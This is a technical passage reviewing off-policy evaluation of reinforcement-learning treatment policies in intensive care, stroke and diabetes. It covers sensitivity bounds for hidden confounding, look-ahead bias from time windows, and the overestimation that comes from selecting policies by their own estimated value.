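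| Assumed Γ | Mortality if no one is treated | Mortality if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 19–26% | 29–38% |
| 2 | 17–29% | 26–41% |
| 4 | 14–38% | 22–50% |
| 16 | 12–52% | 18–61% |
| True value | 32.5% | 22.5% |

The two ranges begin to overlap when Γ is about 1.75. Namkoong and colleagues call such a crossing point the *design sensitivity* of a conclusion. An analyst who was sure that Γ could not exceed 1.5 would wrongly conclude that withholding treatment is the better policy. With Γ at its true value of 16, both ranges contain the truth but are too wide to support any choice. An analyst can't determine the right Γ from the records, so Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the doctors who make the decisions.

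### Confounding at every step

Even a small Γ can allow large bias if the hidden factor influences every decision in a long stay. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which half of the patients will survive and half will die, regardless of treatment. At each step, clinicians treat future survivors with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ) and the others with probability 1/(1 + √Γ).

If Γ is 1.5, these probabilities are 55% and 45%, a difference few people would notice. Among patients treated at one step, 55% survive. Each further treatment makes it more likely that the patient was a future survivor, so among patients treated T times in a row, the odds of survival are Γ^(T/2). After 13 steps, the odds are about 14 to 1. Always treating then appears to give 93% survival and never treating 7%, although both actually give 50%. This bias would remain even with unlimited records and no error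 in the fitted action probabilities.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore focus on cases where the hidden factor affects only one decision, at a known step. Antibiotic treatment for sepsis might be an example. The first decision may depend on an illness that nobody recorded, but a trained team then follows protocols based on recorded measurements.

The simplest lower bound for this case divides every positive return by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. This bound is far too loose because it allows every good outcome to be overrepresented at once. Namkoong and colleagues also require the hidden reweighting to average to one. They then find the worst case with a regression in which outcomes below the fitted value count Γ times as much as outcomes above it.

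They tested the method on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states, eight treatment combinations and at most five steps. The policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and giving them was better. The simulated clinicians tended to give antibiotics to patients with better prospects, so standard estimates exaggerated the benefit. With a true Γ of 5, the new bounds still ranked the policies correctly for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the simple bounds stopped separating the policies at an assumed Γ of 1.75.

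In that simulation, confounding exaggerated a real difference, so even the naive comparison picked the right policy. A second simulation, of speech therapy for minimally verbal autistic children, included a harder case. One policy started with a therapist and added a speech device at week 12 for children responding slowly. The other used the device throughout. Clinicians tended to give the device at week 12 to children who were likely to benefit, and the true Γ was 2.

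The standard estimate was higher for the first policy even when that policy was truly worse. In that case, the bounds at Γ = 2 showed that confounding alone could explain its apparent advantage. When the first policy was truly better, the bounds confirmed its advantage for any Γ up to 4.2.

Both simulations satisfied the single-decision assumption by design, but it looks much less plausible for fluids and vasopressors, because clinicians reassess the patient before every dose. Extending the method to even a few confounded decisions would require different mathematics, since the optimisation problem would no longer be convex. The bounds also depend on importance weights, and Namkoong and colleagues found that poor overlap made estimation difficult beyond about ten steps.

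### Newer sensitivity methods

Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow confounding at every step and build the worst case into fitted Q evaluation. Their parameter Λ limits the ratio between a patient's odds of treatment given the hidden factor and the odds given the recorded state alone. In the reversal example, Λ is 4 while Γ is 16, so readers can't compare the two parameters directly.

Each round of their method replaces the usual regression target with a pessimistic one:

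$$\alpha \times (\text{average target}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{average of the worst } \tfrac{1}{1+\Lambda} \text{ of targets}), \qquad \alpha = \pi_b(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\Lambda}$$

In the reversal example, α is 0.625 for the policy of never treating. The worst fifth of untreated patients all died, so survival could be as low as 0.625 × 78%, or 49%. Mortality could therefore be as high as 51%, close to the 52% limit for Γ = 16.

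This approach assumes that the hidden factor has no memory, so that at each step it depends only on the current recorded state. A passing bedside impression might meet this assumption, but undiagnosed heart failure doesn't, because it persists from one step to the next. The assumption implies that the recorded states satisfy the Markov property, which analysts can test.

It also makes the bounds grow more slowly than in the 13-step example, where the hidden factor stayed the same throughout. In a simple linear model, Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that the possible bias grows at most linearly with the number of steps if disturbances die away over time. If disturbances grow, the bias can still grow exponentially.

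Larger values of Λ widen the bounds and also make them harder to estimate, because the bounds then depend on a smaller tail of the data. In a four-step simulation, the mean squared error rose from 0.29 at Λ = 1 to 2.7 at Λ = 15. Without a correction for errors in locating the tail, it rose to 433.

With more than two treatments, these bounds are valid but can be wider than the assumptions require. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the narrowest possible bounds for a closely related model that limits how far the true transition probabilities can differ from the recorded ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a counterpart for estimators that weight states, also for a hidden factor without memory.

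Shen, Bacak and Kennedy (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects*, study policies that multiply each person's odds of treatment by a fixed factor. For repeated treatments, they show that the data and a limit on confounding determine the narrowest bounds, but they note that no practical estimators exist yet.

Analysts usually choose Λ by comparison with recorded variables. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give the example of a study in which smoking has a Λ of 1.5. An expert who doubts that any hidden variable has twice the explanatory power of smoking might set the limit at 3. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) instead calibrates Λ against bounds from a job-training study that assigned eligibility at random. A randomized benchmark is more objective, but few hospital datasets contain one. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) derives bounds without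 Λ, using assumptions about when confounding can occur.

Medical researchers often report an *E-value* instead. This is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away an observed effect. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In the reversal example, treated patients die 1.5 times as often as untreated ones, so E is about 2.4. Severity is four times as common among the treated and raises mortality more than threefold. Both ratios exceed E, so severity is strong enough to explain the excess deaths among the treated. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the idea to repeated treatments, with a separate value for each stage of follow-up.

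### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

Rhee tested how these problems affect a real evaluation, using a registry from 20 large Korean hospitals. The agent chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs, with or without a statin, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The final reward depended on the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Dividing the score by 6 made each Rankin point worth 0.167.

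Fitted Q evaluation estimated a gain over physicians of +0.0069 (p = 0.048). The gain rose to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when Rhee added a penalty for patients whose condition worsened in the first 72 hours. Even if this gain were real, it would be only about 0.06 Rankin points, and Rhee takes a full point as the smallest clinically important difference.

Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from 743 features recorded before treatment and subtracted the prediction from the final reward. A second version also subtracted the predicted risk of early worsening from the penalty.

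| Outcome score | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard, prognosis subtracted | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| With penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| With penalty, prognosis subtracted from final reward only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| With penalty, prognosis subtracted from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| One-year outcome (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
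| One-year outcome, prognosis subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding". In Rhee's account, the raw outcome score reflects both how sick patients were on arrival and how well treatment worked, and the evaluation conflates the two.

### What subtracting prognosis can change

This explanation can't be right as it stands. If Y is the Rankin score and f(x₀) is the prediction from baseline features, the new final reward is

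$$-\frac{Y - f(x_0)}{6} = -\frac{Y}{6} + \frac{f(x_0)}{6}$$

Baseline features are fixed before any treatment, so for any policy π the true value becomes

$$V'(\pi) = V(\pi) + \frac{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(x_0)]}{6}$$

The added term is the same for every policy and cancels when the analyst subtracts the physicians' value. So the score's dependence on baseline severity, however strong, can't by itself make one fixed policy truly better than another. The same argument applies to the early-worsening penalty. The fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025 must therefore have another cause.

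Rhee may have compared different policies. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort for the policy trained on the standard reward and 2.5% for the one trained after subtraction. Importance weights are calculated without rewards, so the two policies presumably differed. But subtraction shifts every policy's true value by the same amount, so the best policy is the same under both scores. Any difference between the learned policies therefore reflects imperfect training.

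Rhee's adjusted final reward also drops the standard version's extra 0.3 penalty for death and 0.1 bonus for a Rankin score of 0 or 1. Treatment can affect death and recovery, so dropping these terms could change a policy's true gain. But this can't fully explain the lower estimates, because the formulas for the one-year score contain neither term, before or after subtraction, and its estimate still fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

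That leaves estimation error. The clearest evidence for it comes from a separate analysis of statins, in which Rhee fitted separate outcome models to patients who did and didn't receive them, then averaged the difference between the models' predictions. Subtracting prognosis cut the estimated benefit from +0.0355 to +0.0088, although the analysis involved no learned policy and used the same Rankin scale both times. If the models had adjusted fully for baseline features, the subtraction would have made no difference. The models also don't look stable, because elsewhere the study reports a raw benefit of only 0.006 Rankin points for what seems to be the same analysis, compared with 0.21 points here.

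The most likely explanation is confounding by severity, which the fitted models only partly corrected. About 90% of patients received statins, which left few untreated patients for comparison. The agent's state also kept only 421 of the 743 features, so it may have lost some prognostic information.

Subtracting prognosis can help in that situation, as the reversal example shows. Average mortality under the clinicians was 42% for severe cases and 13% for mild ones. If the analyst subtracts these figures from the outcomes but still leaves severity out of the state, treated patients do 6.4 percentage points better than untreated ones. In the raw comparison, they did 11 points worse. The sign is now right, but the true benefit is 10 points, so the adjustment has removed about a third of it. With severity in the state, the comparison gives 10 points with or without subtraction. Rhee estimated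 that the adjustment could remove up to 27% of a real benefit in the stroke data. Correcting for a loss that large would raise the adjusted standard estimate only from +0.0033 to about +0.0045.

Rhee's doubts about the apparent gain are therefore justified, although the proposed mechanism is not. The estimate shifted by more than its own size after a change that should not have affected the result. A more direct test would score one fixed policy with both versions of the reward, because any difference in its estimated gain would have to be estimation error.

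The p-value of 0.0002 is less reliable for the same reason. It comes from 15 cross-validation results whose training sets overlap. Subtracting predicted risk from the early-worsening penalty moved the estimate from −0.0065 to +0.0025, a shift of 0.009 that Rhee found could easily be due to chance (p = 0.279). A gain of 0.0101 is only slightly larger, so it may also be due to chance.

Rhee also reports an E-value of 18.37 for that gain and concludes that the gain would withstand strong unrecorded confounding. But the calculation divides the estimate by its standard error and treats the exponential of the result as a risk ratio, so the E-value rises as the standard error falls. Under other assumptions about how many of the 15 results are independent, the same gain has an E-value of 36 or 302. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard. A common approximation for continuous outcomes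 divides the effect by the outcome's standard deviation instead, and gives an E-value of roughly 1.2. By that measure, a weak unrecorded confounder could account for the whole gain.

Rhee's ratios of 5 to 131 between direct and fitted Q estimates came from about 450 training runs. The largest ratios may be partly due to dividing by fitted Q estimates close to zero. Rhee suggests that published gains of 0.10 to 0.32 might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 under fitted Q evaluation, but calls this speculative. The comparison is doubtful because the table for Rhee's own six-step checklist lists the studies that reported those gains as using weighted importance sampling or matching.

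The stroke problem was also close to a single treatment choice, because the recorded patient state barely changed between the two decision points. Of the 421 state features, 414 were almost identical at both points. Six of the other seven only recorded the treatment given, and the last, a stroke severity score at 24 hours, was missing for about 80% of patients. Standard methods for comparing treatments would therefore have suited the problem, and the data can't show how confounding builds up over a long stay in intensive care.

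## Errors from cutting records into time windows

Hospital staff may measure a patient's blood pressure every few minutes in a crisis and every few hours on a quiet night, and they change doses as needed. Most learning and evaluation methods require one state and one action at regular steps, so researchers usually cut each stay into windows of equal length and summarise what happened in each. Four hours is the standard window in sepsis research. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies in their review used data resampled in this way. Summarising records this way can create confounding that wasn't in the original data.

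Take a patient with these entries, where pressure means mean arterial pressure in mmHg:

| Time | Record |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Pressure 75 |
| 08:30 | Pressure 55 |
| 08:45 | Clinician starts a vasopressor |
| 10:00 | Pressure 70 |
| 11:30 | Pressure 76 |

If one window runs from 08:00 to 12:00, its average pressure is 67, just above the 65 that clinicians commonly aim for. The processed record therefore shows a clinician giving a vasopressor to a patient whose pressure was acceptable. But two of the three readings in that average came after the drug and reflect its effect. Using information from after a decision to describe the patient at the time of the decision is called *look-ahead bias*.

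### How look-ahead hides a drug's benefit

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients. Half have normal blood pressure throughout and get no vasopressor, and 5% of them die. The other half have low blood pressure, and clinicians give a vasopressor to 500 of them, chosen effectively at random. Pressure recovers in 60% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones. Of those whose pressure recovers, 20% die, and of those whose pressure doesn't, 60% die.

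Among patients with low pressure, the drug cuts mortality from 52% to 36%. Mortality across the hospital is 24.5%, and a policy of never treating would raise it to 28.5%. Now suppose the analyst averages pressure over the whole window, and that patients who recover have a normal average:

| Average pressure | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 120 | 400 | 240 |
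| Normal | 300 | 60 | 1,100 | 70 |

In the low group, 60% of patients die with or without the drug, so it looks useless. In the normal group, 20% of treated patients die against 6.4% of untreated ones, so it looks harmful. The drug worked by moving patients from the low group to the normal group, and adjusting for group removes that benefit from the estimate. Reweighting and imputation both estimate 22.5% mortality for never treating. That policy therefore appears to prevent two deaths per hundred patients, but it would actually cause four more.

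*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines this fault in sepsis research. In the misaligned set-up, the state and action come from the same window, while in the shifted set-up, the state summarises one window and the action is the treatment in the next. Tang, Yao and colleagues estimate that about 80% of papers use the misaligned set-up, and they report inappropriate recommendations in nearly half of patient states. The second figure measures bad recommendations rather than bad value estimates, but a study that trains on misaligned records will usually evaluate on them too.

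### What shifting the windows can't fix

Sun and Tang use the shifted set-up in their sepsis experiments. This set-up guarantees that every measurement in the state came before the treatment it is paired with. If the 1,000 patients with low pressure already had it in the previous window, the shift solves the problem, and the estimate for never treating is the correct 28.5%.

In the timeline, the patient's pressure was 75 in the previous window and fell at 08:30, and the clinician gave a vasopressor within 15 minutes. After the shift, the state is 75 before the vasopressor and 67 after it, so the drug seems to have been given to a patient with normal pressure and to have lowered it. Frost and colleagues call this causal inversion, because the reading that prompted the treatment appears in the data as its result.

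If all 1,000 patients' pressure fell in the same window as the treatment decision, the shifted records would give all 2,000 patients a normal starting state. Of the 1,500 untreated patients, 310 died, so the estimate for never treating depends on the alignment and on when pressure fell:

| State paired with the treatment | Estimated mortality if no one is treated |
|---|---|
| Average over the treatment window | 22.5% |
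| Previous window, pressure already low | 28.5% (correct) |
| Previous window, pressure still normal | 20.7% |

In the last case, the shift makes the estimate worse. The hospital recorded the fall in pressure, but the analyst's state leaves it out, so it confounds the estimate as an unrecorded variable would. Whether shifting helps therefore depends on how quickly clinicians respond to what they see.

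### Insulin records from intensive care

Clinicians adjust insulin very quickly after a glucose reading. Frost and colleagues studied 12,238 patients on continuous insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston intensive care database. They found 39,342 pairs in which a high reading was followed within four hours by an increase in the infusion rate, with a median delay of 14 minutes. They also found 2,049 pairs in which a low reading was followed within four hours by a decrease or a stop, with a median delay of eight minutes.

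In more than 70% of the pairs, both events fell inside the same window, and the share rose as the windows widened from one hour to four. This is unsurprising given the delays, since a 14-minute delay that starts at a random moment has a 77% chance of falling within a single one-hour window and a 94% chance of falling within a four-hour one. The windows would have to be about 16 minutes long to reduce that chance to 10%.

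Some of these pairs are more misleading than others. Frost and colleagues counted every pair that shared a window, including any where glucose was already high in the previous window. In those cases, the shifted record still shows high glucose followed by more insulin, which is roughly what happened. The 70% figure is therefore better read as the share of decisions whose immediate trigger is placed on the wrong side of the treatment than as the share for which the record suggests the wrong treatment.

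Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose. For example, readings of 3.0 and 9.0 mmol/L average 6.0, which looks healthy, but the first is low enough to need treatment. Averaging distorts doses too. If a nurse runs insulin at 6 units an hour for one hour, stops it for an hour, and then runs it at 1 unit an hour for two hours, the four-hour average is 2 units an hour. The agent then learns from a dose that nobody chose, and the record no longer shows that the nurse had to stop the infusion.

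### A simulated trial of agents trained on windowed data

To find out how much this matters, Frost and colleagues used simulated patients, on whom they could try the resulting policies. They took ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children, all with type 1 diabetes, from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. Eighteen of the 30 patients supplied the training data, six were used for tuning, and six were kept for the final test.

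The simulator advances in ten-minute steps for up to 48 hours. Frost and colleagues changed it so that each dose stayed in force for a random period between ten minutes and two hours. In place of a clinician, they used a program trained in the simulator. They chose a version from partway through its training, at about 70–80% of its best performance, so that the agents would have competent treatment to learn from and room to improve on it.

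This simulated clinician generated ten million recorded steps, which Frost and colleagues prepared in several ways. The unprocessed version kept each decision and its duration. The interpolated version treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, so a dose that ran for an hour became six identical decisions. The binned versions averaged the data over two or four hours and shifted the observations to the preceding window, so the trial tested only the corrected alignment.

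They trained three algorithms on each version. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded doses. Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are designed to improve on those doses while staying close to actions in the data. They trained each algorithm 50 times on each dataset, then used the finished agents to treat the test patients.

Both Q-learning methods did best with unprocessed data and clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Results were worse with interpolated data, worse still with two-hour windows, and worst with four-hour windows. Every agent trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and their returns were up to 60% lower than those of agents trained on unprocessed data. Among agents trained on resampled data, only those using implicit Q-learning on the interpolated version beat the simulated clinician, and only modestly. Only agents trained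 on unprocessed data consistently kept patients in the healthy glucose range for longer and had fewer episodes end early because of extreme glucose levels.

Fitted Q evaluation didn't reveal the damage from binning. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the simulated clinician scores 1, it gave the agents trained on binned data between 1.5 and 3, when their true scores were around 1 or lower. An analyst with only the binned records would have concluded that these agents were much better than the clinician. The method was reasonably accurate for Q-learning agents trained on unprocessed or interpolated data.

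### Why held-out patients don't expose the fault

Researchers hold back some patients from training to catch patterns that arose by chance. A false pattern created by the processing will also appear in the held-out records if they are processed the same way. If the hospital with 2,000 patients supplied another 2,000 for testing, averaging over the treatment window would again give about 22.5% mortality for never treating. Data from a second hospital with similar patients would give about the same figure, so even external validation could appear to confirm the result.

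The clinicians' own mortality stays correct wherever the windows begin, so the whole processing error goes into the claimed improvement.

In the insulin trial, Frost and colleagues fitted the evaluation model on the same dataset used to train the agents, and took only the starting states from the test patients. Reusing training records can inflate fitted Q estimates. But the same evaluation was accurate for agents trained on unprocessed data, so reuse alone can't explain scores of up to 3. Frost and colleagues think the agents found doses that look highly favourable in the binned data. Those doses then score well in an evaluation based on that data for the same reason.

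### Shorter steps in sepsis

If long windows cause the trouble, shorter ones should reduce it. Of 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour steps. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using the same 18,377 intensive care stays and the same sequence of training and evaluation each time. Their reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, without discounting in the evaluation, so the estimates can be read as survival percentages. The clinicians' figure was 94.1%. For policies trained with the nearest-neighbour model of clinicians' behaviour and evaluated at the step size they were trained on, the importance-weighted estimates on the test set were:

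| Step | Estimated survival | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.2% | 92.6–97.1% | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9% | 92.5–96.7% | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.1% | 92.0–95.7% | 306 |

Estimated survival rises as the steps get shorter, but all four intervals overlap heavily and include the clinicians' figure. The effective sample size falls by more than five-sixths, because with one-hour steps the policy has eight times as many decisions at which it can differ from the clinicians as with eight-hour steps. Shorter windows describe the patient's course better but leave less data for an importance-weighted estimate.

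Sun and Tang recognised that results from policies evaluated on differently cut data are not directly comparable, so they also evaluated policies trained at each step size on data cut at the other three. To evaluate a four-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated its recommended action for four steps. To evaluate a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they assumed it would repeat its first action throughout each window, because the data don't record how the patient changes within that time.

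Policies trained on four-hour steps had an estimated survival of 97.6% on one-hour data and 91.4% on two-hour data, so the implied mortality more than tripled. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference between policies, since Sun and Tang selected one for each combination of step sizes. But the effective sample sizes were only 26 and 45, so chance could easily account for much of it. Coarse data also can't reveal an advantage that comes from acting more often. On four-hour data, the one-hour and two-hour policies had identical estimates to two decimal places, probably because the conversion had turned them into nearly the same policy.

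Sun and Tang conclude that policies trained on one-hour and two-hour steps with the nearest-neighbour model performed best and most consistently. The survival estimates are weak evidence for that ranking. The fitted Q estimates add little because several lie outside their own confidence intervals, such as an estimate of 94.4% with an interval of 94.7–94.9%. The cohort included only stays of at least eight hours, and Sun and Tang set the minimum effective sample sizes for choosing policies by hand. The study does show that changing the step size can change which policy looks best, and by how much.

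### What a dataset must preserve

Many researchers never see the original timings because they work from a dataset that someone else has already summarised. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out what such a summary has to keep. They consider a single decision and assume that the full history before it includes every confounder. Suppose the summary gives several different histories the same released record. The data then determine a policy's value in general only if, for every action the policy might take, the ratio

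$$\frac{\pi_e(a \mid h)}{\pi_b(a \mid h)}$$

is the same for all of the histories h that share a record. This is the one-step importance weight, so a summary may discard anything that doesn't change the weights.

The last case in the hospital example fails this test. The summary put patients whose pressure was about to fall in the same group as those who stayed stable. Clinicians left half of the patients with falling pressure and all of the stable patients untreated, so the correct weights for a policy of never treating are 2 and 1 respectively. Suppose an analyst knows these treatment probabilities but can't tell the two kinds of patient apart. If all 310 untreated deaths were among stable patients, mortality under the policy would be 15.5%. If all of them were among patients whose pressure fell, it would be 31%. The records are consistent with any value in this range, which includes the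 clinicians' 24.5%, and a larger sample would not narrow it.

The condition also explains why the value of the clinicians' own policy can be estimated correctly from any summary: when the target policy is the behaviour policy, every ratio is 1. A comparison between two policies can be sound even when the estimates of their individual values are not. If the policies differ only for patients whose records are unambiguous, the difference in value can be estimated, because whatever the summary obscures affects both policies equally.

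Lee and colleagues measured how much information time windows lose, using data from HeartSteps, a mobile health study that sent people suggestions for physical activity. A later version of the study used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. At 6,590 decision points, they checked whether step counts grouped into windows still showed which side of the threshold a person was on. With five-minute windows, 6.4–6.9% of the decision points became ambiguous, depending on where the windows started. With 30-minute windows, 33–51% did.

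Adding back the recorded 40-minute total resolved every case without restoring any finer timing. This suggests that a sepsis dataset with four-hour windows might be much more useful if it also included the last blood pressure before each dose change. Lee and colleagues didn't evaluate any policy on the HeartSteps data, so their percentages measure lost information, not error in estimated value.

### Models with variable decision intervals

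The alternative is to keep the original timings and use a method that allows for them. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, adapt standard algorithms for this purpose. A *semi-Markov* model treats the time until the next decision as part of what happens after an action. For fitted Q evaluation, the regression target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma^{\Delta t} \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\, Q(s', a')$$

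where Δt is the number of basic time steps until the next decision, s′ is the patient's state at that point, and r is the total reward collected in between, discounted step by step. If every interval lasts one step, this is the ordinary target. With ten-minute steps and γ = 0.99, the value of what follows is multiplied by 0.99 after a ten-minute dose and by 0.89 after a two-hour one.

Fatemi and colleagues built three algorithms on this principle. The one that restricts the policy to actions similar to those in the data was the most robust when records were few or noisy. They also applied the approach to dosing warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, where the time between decisions varies. Such methods remain rare in medicine. Only one of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, also on warfarin, modelled irregular timing explicitly.

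In the insulin trial, Frost and colleagues set γ to 1 for fitted Q evaluation, so discounting can't explain the advantage of the unprocessed data in evaluation. For the agents, having data on how long each dose had lasted probably mattered more. A high insulin rate may be safe for ten minutes but dangerous for two hours. An agent trained on interpolated data learns as if it could always correct the dose after ten minutes, so it may choose a rate that is too high to leave running.

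Even with a semi-Markov model, the estimate is correct only if the wait after a given state and action would be the same under the new policy as in the records. This assumption could fail in a hospital, because nurses may check a patient sooner when they distrust a dose, and they might distrust a program's dose more often than a colleague's.

The simulation couldn't test this because its intervals were random, regardless of the patient's condition. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that limitation and add that their simulated patients had few measurements, which may have made the agents more sensitive to lost information. They also tested only algorithms that learn without building a model of the patient.

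The design also doesn't separate the loss caused by distorted data from the loss caused by a change of schedule. The agents trained on four-hour windows never treated patients on a four-hour schedule. In one version of the simulator they chose a new dose every ten minutes, and in the other at random intervals of up to two hours. Frost and colleagues regard that mismatch as part of the danger, since real wards don't follow a fixed schedule. But an agent that hospitals consulted every four hours might do better than these results suggest.

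The size of the effect probably depends on how long the windows are relative to the time between decisions. The simulated clinician made a new decision every 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour window merged nearly four of them. Where clinicians change treatment only once or twice a day, the same window would merge far fewer decisions, though it could still make the reading that prompted a change appear to come after it.

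## Choosing a policy by its own estimated value

Researchers usually train many policies, with different algorithms, settings and random starting values, then estimate the value of each from the records and report the one with the highest estimate. That estimate will be too high on average, even if the estimator is unbiased for each individual policy.

Suppose 20 learned policies would all give 79% survival, the same as the clinicians, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest of the 20 estimates exceeds the true value by about 1.87 standard deviations on average, so the selected policy appears to give about 84.6% survival. Taking a maximum inflates direct Q estimates for the same reason. The chance that at least one of the 20 policies has a 95% confidence interval entirely above 79% is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about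 40%.

Real candidate policies are evaluated on the same records, so their errors are correlated, and an error common to all of them doesn't affect which one is chosen. A correlation of 0.75 between every pair would halve the overestimate. When standard errors differ, picking the highest estimate also favours the policies with the least evidence behind them. Suppose all 20 policies are equally good, but 19 stay close to clinical practice and have standard errors of 1 point, while the last departs from it and has a standard error of 6. The last policy will be chosen about 38% of the time, and when it is, its estimate will be about six points too high.

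The standard fix is to choose the policy on one set of patients and estimate its value on another. Chance errors in the new records are unrelated to the choice, so the expected estimate returns to 79%. But errors caused by confounding, missing overlap or poorly chosen time windows can recur in the new records and remain in the estimate. Suppose each of the 20 estimates contains a chance error and a persistent error, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. The chosen policy's estimate is then 7.9 points too high on average. Testing on new patients removes half of that excess, but the other half remains however many patients are added. The fix also fails if the test patients are used to choose again, as when an analyst scores five shortlisted policies on them and reports the best result.

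### Training against the estimate

An algorithm that adjusts a policy to raise its estimated value searches through far more than 20 candidates. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) describes what such a search can find when the estimate uses importance weights.

A policy can affect which patients count in a weighted estimate of its value, even though it can't determine which patients arrive. If the policy would have chosen a different treatment for a patient in the data who died, that death drops out and the estimate improves, whether or not the different treatment would have helped.

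Their worked example has a single decision, with many kinds of case and many possible actions. For half the kinds of case, one action earns 1 and the rest earn 0. For the other half, half the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. The best possible policy averages 0. There are few records, with actions chosen at random, and only one shows a reward of 1. The policy with the highest estimate repeats that success and, in every other recorded case, picks an action that was not tried there. The estimate therefore gives weight only to the success and equals 1. If the policy chooses arbitrarily among the many untried actions, its true value is about −1.5.

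Several obvious fixes do not solve this problem. A separate validation set does not help because its sickest patients mostly received the same treatments as those in the training set, so the estimate for a policy that avoids those treatments still leaves out their deaths. Adding a constant to make every reward non-negative helps with ordinary importance sampling but not with weighted importance sampling, where it raises every policy's estimate equally. Allowing only actions that clinicians would take with some minimum probability can also fail, because an action can meet that threshold even when no similar patient in the records received it, especially if the probabilities are themselves estimates.

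Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill instead allow an action only if the records show it was taken for that patient or for one within a set distance in the state space. They tested this rule on a simulator of brain tumour growth with 30 monthly chemotherapy decisions, using 1,000 simulated patients for training and 1,000 for validation. On their scale, 0 is random treatment and 100 is the best policy found by training inside the simulator. They used two versions of the task, one with a complete state and one whose state omits relevant history.

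| Training method | True value, incomplete state | Overestimate | True value, complete state | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby recorded actions only | 95.9 | −1.3 | 89.5 | 5.1 |
| Minimum clinician probability | 77.0 | 16.1 | 69.2 | 24.9 |
| Penalty for high variance | 77.3 | 15.7 | 63.3 | 30.8 |

The overestimates come from validation data, so they confirm that a separate validation set isn't enough. The evidence is stronger for the complete state, where the overestimates of 25 and 31 points are roughly two and a half times their standard errors. With only five runs, the other two overestimates, of about 16 points, have standard errors of about 14. The new rule also left some overestimation for the complete state.

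On hospital sepsis records, the same method gave an estimated value of 92.3, compared with 81.1 for the clinicians, with an effective sample size of 437 from 2,995 test patients. The estimate fell to 86.4 when a neural network replaced nearest neighbours as the model of clinicians' behaviour. The rule prevents a policy from avoiding bad outcomes by choosing actions that clinicians never tried, but it does not protect against confounding among the actions they did try.

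### Right order, wrong values

An estimator can be wrong about every policy's value and still rank the policies correctly. If it overestimates survival under every learned policy by ten percentage points, the best policy still ranks first, but each policy's apparent advantage over the clinicians is also ten points too large. A correct ranking is therefore enough to choose among learned policies, but not to claim that the chosen one improves on current care.

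Researchers use different measures for the two kinds of error. Mean squared error measures how far estimates are from true values. Spearman's rank correlation compares the estimated order with the true one, and is 1 if the two orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated. *Regret* is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the one the estimator chose.

Tang and Wiens measured ranking in their simulated sepsis task, where they could calculate every policy's true value. The 96 candidates came from one learning algorithm with different network sizes, learning rates and amounts of training. Each of ten repetitions used 10,000 validation trajectories of up to 20 steps, with treatments chosen at random. The average rank correlations were:

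| Score used to rank the policies | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned simulator | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust estimator, using fitted Q | 0.64 |
| Q values or prediction errors from training | Below 0.3 |

The learned simulator gave nearly every policy a value close to zero but still ranked the policies moderately well. Weighted importance sampling's estimates for policies with positive true values covered almost the whole range from −1 (certain death) to +1 (certain survival), but the method usually separated good policies from bad ones. The doubly robust estimator ranked policies worse than either of the methods it combines, and the policy it ranked first sometimes had a regret above 0.5, equivalent to about 25 percentage points of survival. With every estimator except the training-time scores,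 the five top-ranked policies nearly always included one about as good as the best.

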